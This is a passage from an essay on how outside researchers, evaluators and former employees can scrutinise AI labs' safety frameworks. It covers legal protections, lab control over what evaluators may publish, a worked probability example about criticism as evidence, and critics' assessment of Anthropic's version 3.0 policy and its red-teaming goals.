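Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. This helps, but it doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts. It is less clear how the policy applies to someone who tricks a model into giving a harmful answer without breaking into a computer.

Researchers who work with a company's permission have more access but may have less freedom to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic didn't use its veto over METR's reviews, but readers can't know how many other reviewers softened criticism for fear of losing access.

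The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators without specifying what that means, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They warn that evaluators often get little time and limited access and information, which can make their results less reliable.

Former employees may know more than any outsider, but contracts can keep them quiet. The Future of Life Institute considers Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but says the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Anthropic has promised not to use such agreements to block safety criticism. Promises like this are therefore useful, though they don't help researchers who never worked for the company.

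### When surviving criticism is evidence

A claim may go unrefuted because it is true or because nobody was able to refute it. Suppose that if a framework had a serious flaw, well-informed critics would find and publish it 80% of the time, while critics who see only a summary would do so 10% of the time. Suppose also that neither group ever raises a false alarm. If a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance of a serious flaw and critics publish none, that chance falls to 17% with the informed critics but only to 47% with the others. These figures are invented, but they show why a company can't gain much credibility from surviving public criticism if it has kept its evidence secret.

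Critics also need a reason to look for problems and enough skill to recognise them. The critics of version 3.0 had both. They had followed the policy for years, and some felt that Anthropic had misled them personally, so they were motivated to attack any weak argument in its defence.

The critic who accused Anthropic of breaking its promise agreed with one of Karnofsky's main claims, that the old security targets were unachievable, and had said so long before the company did. This agreement is good evidence for the claim because the critic had a strong motive to disagree. It also counts against Anthropic's earlier judgement, because staff had assured the critic that the company was on track to meet those targets.

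The claim that version 3.0 will reduce risk more than its predecessor has not held up to criticism in the same way. Karnofsky answered many objections individually and in detail, including some raised before publication, which is much better than a general statement that the company welcomes feedback. But he answered the central objection by predicting that the roadmap would motivate staff about as well as the threat of a pause, and he admitted he was unsure of this.

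Changes to a framework are stronger evidence when the company gives something up by making them. Anthropic clarified two passages after readers complained, which shows that it was reading the criticism. Giving the Trust the power to demand an external review was a larger concession, because a review could embarrass the company. No critic has yet persuaded Anthropic to restore a condition that would delay a release.

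Anthropic's roadmap will soon provide a better test of whether a public goal is enough to get the work done. According to Mowshowitz, the company aims to have world-class internal red-teaming, meant to outperform its bug bounties, by 1 January 2027. Critics will be able to judge the result if Anthropic publishes the comparison in enough detail for them to check it. If the company misses the date, they can see whether it says so or lowers the goal.
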